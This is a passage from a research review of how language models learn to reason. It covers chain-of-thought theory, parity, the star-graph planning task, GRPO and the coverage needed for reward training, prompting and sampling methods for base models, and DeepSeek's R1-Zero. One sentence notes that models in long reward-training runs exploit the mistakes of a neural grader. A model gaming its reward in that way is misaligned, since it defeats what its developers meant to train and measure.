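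The limits assume that the precision of the model's arithmetic grows only slowly with the length of the text. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention, the operation that lets a token draw on earlier ones, and a slightly altered way of rescaling values between layers. Under the stricter assumption that each number has a fixed number of bits, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that models answering immediately can solve only problems in a smaller class, $\mathsf{AC}^0$, whose circuits have no majority gates. With $T$ written steps, the same models can solve anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can. In the paper's experiments, writing steps greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks, especially for models with few layers.

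According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, while a chain of unlimited length lets them simulate any computer program. Transformers can also compute serially by running their layers in a loop. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a transformer can match any deterministic chain of thought, using as many loops as the chain has steps.

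All these theorems are about what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, on inputs of any length. A model with many layers may not need written steps for short inputs, and a long chain of thought doesn't help a model that hasn't learned what to write in it.

### Parity, with and without steps

Parity shows the difference between computing something and learning it. The task is to say whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones (answer 1) or an even number (answer 0). The answer for 101101 is 0 because it has four ones.

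A model that works in steps can keep a running answer as it reads. For 101101, the running parity after each bit is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Each step needs only the previous result and the next bit, so the model has just four cases to learn, and they work for a string of any length.

Without intermediate steps, the model has to use all six bits at once. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so a model that uses only five does no better than chance. Whether a transformer can compute parity this way for long strings depends on the assumptions above. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that $\mathsf{AC}^0$ circuits can't compute parity, so a model with fixed precision can't either. Circuits with majority gates can, so a model with somewhat more precision might be able to.

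Learning is harder still when only some of the bits count and the learner must find out which. With 30 bits there are $2^{30}$ possible subsets, about a billion. Every wrong subset gives the right answer on exactly half of all strings, whether it is off by one position or ten, so the learner can't tell when it is getting closer. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) cites proofs that variants of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, need on the order of $2^n$ steps to learn the parity of $n$ bits from inputs and answers alone.

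The problem becomes easy if the training text includes the right intermediate results. Malach shows this for a very weak model, a linear predictor, which scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the tokens so far and picks the highest. A linear predictor can't compute the parity of even two bits $a$ and $b$ directly. But if it first writes a token $c$ that is 1 only if both bits are 1, it can then output 1 exactly when $a + b - 2c$ is at least 1, which is correct in all four cases. For $n$ bits, the number of extra tokens needs to grow only as $\log n$.

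His general theorem covers any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. For each such function, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor will efficiently learn to approximate it. The texts have to include the intermediate steps of the calculation, and their length grows polynomially with its running time. In an experiment, Malach trained a simple network with no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers, using text with the whole procedure written out. It gave exactly the right product 96.9% of the time, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4, which had no such special training.

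This theorem shows that next-token prediction can teach reasoning given the right text, but not that such text is available. Malach notes that it may be costly or even impossible to obtain, and he does not consider models that pick up reasoning from a large general corpus. The proof also assumes that one predictor in the class gets every token of the training text right, so the text cannot contain slips or arbitrary choices of wording. To guarantee that no more than 1% of 1,000-token solutions contain an error, it requires an error rate of 0.001% at each position.

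Writers also skip steps they think their readers can fill in. Malach shows that, for parity, combining $k$ bits in each written step instead of two shortens the text by a factor of about $k$, but the computation that gradient descent and similar methods need to learn the step grows exponentially with $k$. A proof that leaves three routine lines to the reader could therefore be much less useful for training than one that includes them, though nobody has shown that the same relationship holds for mathematical prose.

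### How the right answer can hide the need to plan

Next-token training can also fail when the text contains the solution but in an unhelpful order. Bachmann and Nagarajan show this with a deliberately easy puzzle, based on a graph in which several arms of equal length extend from a central node. The model is given a shuffled list of connections, the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the centre to the goal.

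Suppose the centre is 7 and the arms are 7→12→31→5 and 7→44→9→28. If the goal is 28, the answer is 7, 44, 9, 28. The only decision is whether to go from 7 to 12 or to 44. The simplest way to decide is to work backwards from the goal, from 28 to 9 to 44, since every node has only one predecessor.

During training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. To predict 9, it can find the connection that starts at 44 and copy the other end, and it can get 28 from 9 in the same way. It can make both predictions without knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

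Once a model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later tokens, and only the first choice still requires planning. To get that choice right, the model must find the whole backward search at once, because a partly correct search doesn't improve its prediction. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and all but one give an effectively random answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under assumptions of this kind, that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

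They trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 such graphs. The models fit the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right arm about as often as guessing would, once in $d$ tries, where $d$ is the number of arms. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that arm to its tip nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal, as a model using the shortcut would. The exceptions were some graphs with many arms. One of the models was GPT-2 Large, already pretrained on internet text, and it did no better. On this task, at least, pretraining gave no head start, although GPT-2 is weak by today's standards.

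Two changes to the training support the explanation. When models learned to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, even small ones trained from scratch solved the task. The second change replaced the correct earlier tokens with uninformative ones, so the model had to produce the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training examples, but they learned to plan on some of the easier graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that the second method did not work consistently but still counts it as evidence against teacher forcing.

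This failure is different from the better-known one that LeCun and others warn about, in which small errors compound. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model may have learned a good plan and failed only to carry it out, in which case checking for errors and going back can correct the mistakes. Deliberate reasoning includes this kind of checking. But on the star graph the model has no plan to recover, because it never learned to choose the first step.

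The star graph doesn't contradict Malach either. In his training texts, the intermediate results come before the answer that depends on them. If a text included the backward search before the forward path, every step of the star graph would be easy too. What a model can learn from real documents therefore depends on how often they put the plan first. An author who outlines an argument before giving it supplies some of the plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories cause the same trouble as the star graph, since an author may have to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page, but they offer this as a conjecture.

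### The missing thoughts

We can write the general problem as a formula. Let $x$ be a problem, $y$ the text that follows it, and $z$ the thoughts that led the author from one to the other. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

In the encyclopedia example, $z$ is the fact that France's capital is Paris, and on the star graph it is the backward search. Internet text contains many pairs of $x$ and $y$ but rarely includes $z$.

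Suppose a model thinks carefully about a problem 20% of the time and carelessly the other 80%. It gets the right answer with probability 0.9 when it is careful and 0.05 when it is careless. The overall probability of a right answer is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22$. Of the right answers, $0.18/0.22$, or 82%, come from careful thinking. A method that sampled thoughts and credited each by how probable it made the author's answer would therefore strongly reinforce careful thinking.

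Ordinary pretraining doesn't do this, because it generates no thoughts. It adjusts the parameters to make $y$ more probable immediately after $x$. The model can still learn to do some thinking inside its layers, but only as much as fits into a single pass per token, which the results on serial computation show is limited. Developers can fill in the missing $z$ by paying people to write it, having another model write it, or training a model to generate thoughts that help it predict the text.

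RLVR also makes a model generate $z$, since the model samples its working along with the answer. RLVR doesn't need thoughts written in advance, but it has to find good ones by trial and error.

### Why reward needs a starting point

The method of sampling a group of solutions and standardising their rewards, described at the start, goes by the name GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. Leaving out refinements that keep each update small, it changes the parameters in the direction

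$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x),$$

where $G$ is the number of solutions in the group, $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to its $i$-th solution, and $\hat A_i$ is that solution's standardised reward (its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation). If all the rewards are equal, each one equals the mean and the difference is zero. The standard deviation is zero as well, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every $\hat A_i$ is then zero, and the group contributes no gradient from the reward. This happens when all the solutions are right as well as when all are wrong.

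If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1-p)^{16}$. At $p = 0.01$ this is about 15%, so groups with a success turn up regularly. A lone success gets a large weight, +3.87, against −0.26 for each failure. At $p = 10^{-6}$ the chance is 0.0016%, and the model would need 62,500 groups on average to produce one success. Reward training can therefore make a rare ability reliable fairly quickly, but while the ability is extremely rare, almost no training on it takes place.

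An untrained model starts from a far lower probability. If it picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability that it writes a given 20-token answer is $50{,}000^{-20}$, or about $10^{-94}$. Most problems allow many correct wordings, but even $10^{20}$ of them would raise that probability only to $10^{-74}$.

This calculation depends on the length of the answer and the size of the vocabulary. If the answer is a single digit and the model can write only digits, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so reward training can begin immediately. The argument therefore rules out starting reward training from nothing in the space of all English text, but not in a small artificial world.

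One way to reduce the difficulty, even in large spaces, is to begin with easier tasks. If a problem requires five skills and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, it will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If it instead works up through easier problems that each add one new skill, it will succeed about once in ten attempts at every stage.

The other is partial credit. If a checker marked each of the random model's tokens right or wrong as it was produced, the model would need about 50,000 tries per token, or a million for the whole 20-token answer. But a checker that detailed must already contain the answer, and next-token prediction would then teach the same thing with far less effort. Realistic partial credit, such as counting how many of a program's tests pass, gives more feedback than checking only the final answer but less than checking every token.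 Someone has to design the partial credit or arrange the easier tasks, and a badly designed scheme can reward steps that don't lead to the answer.

### What a base model must already cover

Theorists call the probability that a model gives to good solutions its coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask whether next-token prediction produces it. They define

$$\text{Cov}_N = P\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

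where $\pi$ is the process that generated the training text and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. In words, this is the share of real responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too improbable, so a low value means good coverage. They prove that, when the data themselves contain good solutions often enough, low values are necessary and sufficient for a model to do well when it draws about $N$ samples and a checker keeps the best. This is the same quantity as pass@$N$.

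The main theorem is encouraging for pretraining because it shows that coverage need not get worse as responses get longer, even though the excess loss over a whole response, meaning the part that a perfect model would avoid, tends to grow with length. Coverage can also improve faster than the loss as the training data increase. A simple example shows how a model can have good coverage despite a very high loss. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a thousand and the training data contain 500 examples. There is about a 61% chance that the event never occurs in the data, in which case a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, because the event will happen eventually, but it still covers 99.9% of cases.

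In their experiments on a graph task, too, the loss kept improving as training went on while coverage sometimes got worse, so the version of the model with the lowest loss was not the best at producing at least one correct solution in many attempts. Pretraining loss is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a base model will respond to reward training.

The theorem assumes a good deal, however:

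- The training text must already contain successful responses to the task at a reasonable rate. If authors seldom write down their thoughts, a model can cover their text very well and still give little probability to good thinking. In the example just given, careful reasoning might be exactly the one case in a thousand that the model misses.
- Test problems must come from the same distribution as those in the training text. The theorem promises nothing about unfamiliar problems, which are the ones that matter most for deliberate reasoning.
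- Some setting of the parameters must reproduce the data distribution exactly, and the main result concerns the best possible fit to the data. For ordinary gradient descent in a simplified model, Chen, Huang and colleagues find that coverage can get worse with length after all, though rescaling the gradients repairs this.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, approach the matter from the other end and ask what reward training needs from its starting point. They study training that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\pi^*$ is the best model under that trade-off, the coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all problems and responses, of $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Roughly, it is the number of samples one must draw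 from the base model before a good response turns up by chance. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any algorithm of this kind must draw is at least about

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, unless it checks a sizeable fraction of all possible responses.

The proof uses a problem with a single good response hidden among a vast number of bad ones. An algorithm can either search blindly through parameter settings, which takes exponentially long, or sample from the base model until the good response appears. Cleverer exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers to check, even with poor coverage, but it can't avoid the heavy computation. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps both the checking and the computation manageable when coverage is good.

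The second term in the minimum reflects the penalty, which limits how far training can move the model from the base model. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the best model under the penalty multiplies the base model's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is about 22,000. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time would then reach 99.6%, but one that it solves once in a million attempts would reach only about 2%, even with perfect training. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about $10^{43}$, so large that the penalty no longer matters. Training can also omit the penalty, which leaves only the difficulty of ever sampling a success.

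The lower bound does not limit every kind of post-training. It holds for a simplified model in which training only reweights fixed features of a response, roughly as if all but the last layer were frozen, and the algorithm learns about responses only by sampling them. In practice, developers can also train a language model on worked solutions from other sources. The hard case in the proof involves a single problem, while real training uses thousands, and practice on the easy ones may make success on the hard ones more likely.

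Foster and colleagues also show one way to avoid their own bound. Suppose the base model gives each of the 20 tokens in a good solution half the probability it should have. The ratio for the whole solution is $2^{20}$, about a million, but the ratio for each token is only 2. Under a further assumption about what the model can represent, the work needed by an algorithm that explores step by step depends on the per-token ratio. This is a formal counterpart of partial credit, and it suggests that a base model may only need to make each good step reasonably likely, even if it rarely produces them all in one solution.

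Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, ask whether RLVR can take a model beyond what its base model could do. They point out that the final operation in a language model, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability. The base model can therefore produce any finite solution unless the sampling rules exclude unlikely tokens, and training can in principle raise a solution's probability from negligible to substantial. The limit they describe is a practical tendency rather than an absolute barrier. In their tests, models could solve some new problems after RLVR but could no longer solve a larger number of others.

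For this reason they count a problem as within reach if at least one of a fixed number of sampled solutions passes the check, much as pass@$k$ does. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$. If $s = 10^{-5}$, even 8,192 attempts have only about an 8% chance of producing a success, so usually they all fail. If $s = 10^{-20}$, they almost certainly all fail. The difference hardly matters for reward training on either problem alone. But if practice on easier problems raised both success rates a thousandfold, the first would reach 1%, high enough to learn from, while the second would be $10^{-17}$, still far too low.

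## How well pretrained models reason before further training

The simplest way to find out what a base model can do is to keep its parameters fixed and change only its prompt or the method for choosing its tokens. Any improvement then can't come from further training. Some of it may still come from help in the prompt, because a detailed prompt can teach the model a method as well as bring out one it already has. Since 2022, researchers have reduced this help from full worked examples to a single word, and in some tests to nothing.

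### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved word problems before each new one. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the working shows that the cans hold 6 balls, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. The new problem might be about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model answered 27 when the solved problems gave only answers. When they also included the working, the model subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and correctly answered 9.

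Writing out the steps before answering more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record and beat a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task. PaLM is the better evidence because it had only been pretrained, whereas the GPT-3 versions were presumably InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered immediately.

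To find out why the working helped, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave the model extra passes through its layers, but accuracy stayed about the same as with no working. This fits the theory of serial computation, since the dots hold no intermediate results for later passes to use. Putting the explanation after the answer didn't help either, so the benefit didn't come only from reminding the model of relevant facts.

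In a check of the working behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another large Google model, 48 answers followed from sound steps and two were right by luck. Of 50 wrong answers, 23 came from working that was nearly right but had a calculation slip or a missing step. The other 27 came from working that was incoherent or showed a serious misunderstanding.

Eight worked examples in a prompt show a model how to split a problem into steps, though they are too few to teach it arithmetic. Worked examples by three different writers all led to much better results than examples that gave only the answers, and so did worked examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training problems. The exact wording therefore mattered little, which suggests that on problems like these the examples helped mainly by prompting the model to show its steps.

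### From an instruction to no prompt

Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that a single instruction, "Let's think step by step", could replace the examples. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tried this kind of instruction on models without instruction tuning. They then gave the models only a question and a cue for the answer, and changed how the models chose their first token.

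Greedy decoding means choosing the most probable token at every step. Wang and Zhou instead produced ten versions of each answer, starting the first with the most probable token, the second with the second most probable, and so on. They then continued each version greedily.

One GSM8K problem asks what Kylar pays for 16 glasses if a glass costs \$5 but every second one costs 60% of that price. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered \$60 when it picked its most likely next token at each step, and three other responses gave the same figure. The response that started with the model's tenth choice of first word, "We", planned to price all 16 glasses at \$5 and then take 40% off eight of them. It reached the right answer, \$64.

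The method then has to pick one version without access to the correct answer. For each version, Wang and Zhou measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely candidates for each token of the final answer, then averaged across tokens. The average was 0.994 for the \$64 answer and 0.029 for the \$60 answer from greedy decoding. In the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the versions with the largest average gap contained step-by-step working.

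| GSM8K accuracy | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Vote among ten sampled answers | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Ten first tokens, largest gap | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Instruction to work in steps, greedy decoding | 17.5% | 75.1% |

An instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8% with greedy decoding, so trying other first tokens closed most of the gap between the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The pretrained model could already work through many of these problems but seldom started its answers that way. Wang and Zhou suggest that its pretraining text consisted mostly of simpler questions, which encouraged it to answer immediately. Mistral's gains also show that the threshold of 100 billion parameters did not hold for later models.

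The method helped much less with longer puzzles. In one puzzle, several people in turn may or may not flip a coin, and the model must say whether the coin is still heads up. With two people, PaLM-2 Large's accuracy rose from 70% to 94%. With four, it rose only from 48% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. This is the parity problem again, and a model that had learned to keep a running answer should manage four people almost as easily as two. PaLM-2 Large wrote out the steps but lost track of which side was up. In arithmetic with several operations, it tended to calculate from left to right instead of following the correct order of operations.

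Wang and Zhou found that the model relies more on worked examples for such puzzles, mostly copying the procedure in the prompt. So whether a prompt draws out an ability the model already has or supplies a new one depends on the task, even for the same model.

### Finding and fixing mistakes

Deliberate reasoning requires a model to revise its steps as well as write them. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tests this ability at 40 points in the pretraining of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. For most of the six sets of problems, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o insert small errors into correct solutions so that they led to wrong answers. They then added "Wait," and let a partly trained OLMo-2 model continue. On one puzzle, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote, after training on 198 billion tokens, "Wait, we forgot the cow!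 So the answer is 8."

The researchers scored the final answers and had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether the text explicitly recognised a mistake. They estimated pretraining compute as six operations per parameter per token, or about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations for the model in the cow example. Accuracy rose with compute on all six sets of problems. Its correlation with the logarithm of compute, which measures how regular the rise was rather than how large, averaged 0.76. On the mathematics problems, most of the gain came from answers that explicitly recognised a mistake.

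"Wait," is itself a hint, but even when the researchers removed it, models recovered more often as pretraining went on. Models did better with "Wait," than without it, and better still with "Wait, I made a mistake". When a model followed the plain "Wait," by pointing out an error, it was about as accurate as one that had been told there was an error. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in noticing the error.

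The scoring is generous, since a right answer counts as reflection even if the model ignored the flawed solution and solved the problem from scratch. A harder version of the test gave the models their own wrong solutions to problems that every tested checkpoint of the same size had failed. In 154 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model corrected at least one solution. The paper at one point calls this 64.2% of task attempts, but each combination covered dozens or hundreds of problems.

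With more pretraining, the models wrote more often that they had made a mistake, but their accuracy in correcting their own errors improved less consistently. On GSM8K, the logarithm of compute had a correlation of 0.75 with how often they admitted a mistake and only 0.26 with accuracy.

### Base models that answer like chatbots

Finished base models also reflect without planted errors. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model that was trained directly with rewards to produce R1-Zero. They gave it 500 questions from MATH in R1-Zero's prompt format and found passages such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero is known for similar "aha moments", in which it stops to reconsider, and many people had attributed them to the reward training.

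Liu and colleagues counted a response as reflective only if it contained a phrase such as "recheck" and GPT-4o-mini also judged that it showed reflection, because either test alone gave false positives. For example, one response contained "check again" but was only trying one number after another. By this count, nearly all the base models they tested showed some reflection. They also found that R1-Zero's answers were not consistently more accurate when it reflected, so reflection is weak evidence of good reasoning even after reward training.

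The format of the question mattered enormously. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B with greedy decoding on MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems, and presented the problems in four ways:

| Presentation | Correct |
|---|---|
| The bare question | 69.0% |
| After four worked examples | 61.6% |
| In Qwen's chat format | 50.6% |
| In R1-Zero's format | 0.0% |

The parameters were the same every time, so a base model's low score may show only that the format didn't suit it. If the score rises after reward training, part of the gain may come from the model adapting to the format.

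It is also odd that the bare question worked best. A model that only predicts text will often continue a question with more text of the same kind, as DeepSeek-V3-Base frequently did. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. Liu and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained partly on question-and-answer data from chat models, and they suspect that its developers joined each question directly to its answer. If so, the base model had already received something close to instruction tuning.

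### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the model no worked examples and no check on its answers. They use only the probabilities that the base model itself gives to whole responses. If $p(x)$ is the probability of response $x$, they aim to sample from

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the value they use, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

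Karan and Du's method, power sampling, sharpens the distribution over whole responses, whereas low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens the distribution over each next token separately. Suppose a response can begin with A, which leads to one continuation with an overall probability of 0.4, or with B, which leads to three continuations with a probability of 0.2 each, and that both methods raise probabilities to the fourth power. Low-temperature sampling gives A and B weights of $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so the model starts with B about 84% of the time. Power sampling gives them weights of $0.4^4$ and $3 \times 0.2^4$, so the model starts with A about 84% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a first step that leads to one relatively probable solution over a step that leads to several less probable ones.

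Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, so the method approximates it with a standard technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there.
3. The program compares the old and new versions. If $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ as a rewrite of $x$, it accepts the new version with probability
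$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}.$$
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The ratio in the third step depends only on the relative probabilities of two responses, so the sum that is impossible to compute cancels out. The program sometimes accepts a less probable response, which stops it from getting stuck on the first decent one.

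Karan and Du compared the results with those from RLVR on the MATH training problems. That training did not include programming problems like those in HumanEval, the set on which OpenAI tested Codex.

| Accuracy | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
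| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On mathematics, power sampling recovered about 87% of the RLVR gain for one model and 86% for another. But low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, so over half of the apparent benefit of RLVR in this comparison came from sampling less randomly. Karan and Du's third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, adds little evidence because it is not a base model and RLVR barely changed its score on MATH-500.

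Power sampling generates about $N_{\text{steps}}T/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where $N_{\text{steps}}$ is the number of rewrites per block, $T$ the length of the response and $B$ the length of a block. With 10 rewrites per block, a 679-token response and 192-token blocks, this is 8.84 times as many. Karan and Du estimate that running their method once over a set of problems takes about as much generation as one pass of RLVR over a set of the same size. However, a developer only has to do RLVR once, while power sampling generates extra tokens for every question.

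Later work needs less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain, and concentrates the rewriting there.

Power sampling did less well in a test on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used Karan and Du's main settings with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Across three base models, power sampling raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, against about 13 points for RLVR. The baseline was sampling at a fairly low temperature, which already captures the easy part of the gain. On AIME, a much harder competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2025 problems, it reached 13.75%, compared with 13.33%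 for greedy decoding and 22.92% for the RLVR model. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses that gave no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

On four years of AIME papers, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10% of the problems with one sample, and 30% with at least one of 16 samples. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtook their reward-trained versions when both had enough attempts. They also read the working behind rare successes on AIME 2024. In five of six clear cases, at least one of the base model's correct answers had valid reasoning behind it. So Qwen3-4B-Base probably produces some good solutions too, but doesn't reliably give them the highest probability. RLVR can favour them because it checks the answers.

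Even on easy problems, high probability is not always a good sign that an answer is correct. When Wang and Zhou used total probability to choose among their ten versions of each answer, PaLM-2 Large got 37 of 100 GSM8K questions right, compared with 44 under greedy decoding. A short answer often has a higher total probability than a page of working because it has fewer tokens. Power sampling therefore probably works best for models that write out their steps by default, as the Qwen models do, which they may have learned to do from chat data.

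### Which documents the answers draw on

A base model could also do well by recalling solutions it has seen. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this by estimating how much each pretraining document affected an answer. The direct way is to leave a document out and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. They approximated the effect with an influence function,

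$$I(d) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d, \theta).$$

Reading from the right, $\nabla L(d, \theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on document $d$ pushes the parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse turns that push into an estimate of how the parameters would move. The function $f$ measures how well the model predicts the answer, and its gradient turns the movement into a change in $f$.

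Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one slope question usually had a similar influence on other slope questions with different numbers. Pages that explained the formula for a slope, or computed a slope in code, repeatedly appeared near the top of the rankings. Code was heavily overrepresented both among the documents that made the worked answers more probable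 and among those that made them less probable.

This is good evidence against simple recall, and it suggests that models can learn a procedure during pretraining from scattered examples of its use. But the tasks were easy enough that the models already solved them at least 80% of the time, and instruction-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers. The score also covers the whole written solution, so some documents may rank highly because the model learned from them how solutions are worded. The study doesn't examine whether models check or abandon steps.

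### Reasoning that other models wrote

The main weakness of nearly all these tests is the text that the models learned from. Worked solutions count as ordinary text if people wrote them, but not if chatbots did, because developers had often trained those chatbots with human feedback or rewards. A base model that imitates their output indirectly gets some of the benefit of that training, even though it was itself trained only to predict tokens. Mid-training adds to the problem because developers select its text partly to improve reasoning.

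The Qwen models are the clearest case, and much of the strongest evidence depends on them. Zhang and colleagues found that making Qwen3-4B-Base begin its answers with "Alright" raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase over a third as large as the gain from RLVR. They cite other 2026 work that traces this opening to Qwen3's training data. One word can't teach a model to solve competition problems, so the base model already had the ability. But the model may have learned it by imitating solutions that began the same way.

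Base models from different families also use different words when they reflect. In the responses that Liu and colleagues collected, "re-evaluate" and "verify again" were common in Qwen2.5 models and absent from DeepSeek models, while Llama models tended to use "think again". They attribute this to differences in pretraining data. The differences alone don't show whether people or other models wrote the text the models learned these phrases from.

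PaLM provides cleaner evidence. Wei and colleagues tested it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it can't have learned from ChatGPT's answers. But its prompt included eight worked examples, the most help any of these tests gave. The early OLMo-2 checkpoints are also useful, because *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* describes their data as organic web text and calls the amount of explicit reflection after training on it surprising. Those models recovered from planted errors, mostly after a cue, and were much worse at correcting their own errors.

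A better test would give a large base model, trained only on text from before late 2022, questions newer than that text and no added prompting, then count how often it reaches the answer through sound steps. If it did as well as a recent base model of similar size and training compute, the reasoning by other models in recent training text would matter little. If it did much worse, a good part of recent base models' head start would come from text written by earlier post-trained models.

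## What reinforcement learning adds to what a model can solve

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had made by applying RLVR to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program gave each solution credit for a correct result and for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the requested tags, but not for the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade the solutions because models in long training runs tend to exploit such a network's mistakes.

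Training took 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy with one sample per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote among 16 samples reached 86.7%. Early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give 71.0% for one sample, the figure DeepSeek first published. The solutions also became steadily longer. Length and accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

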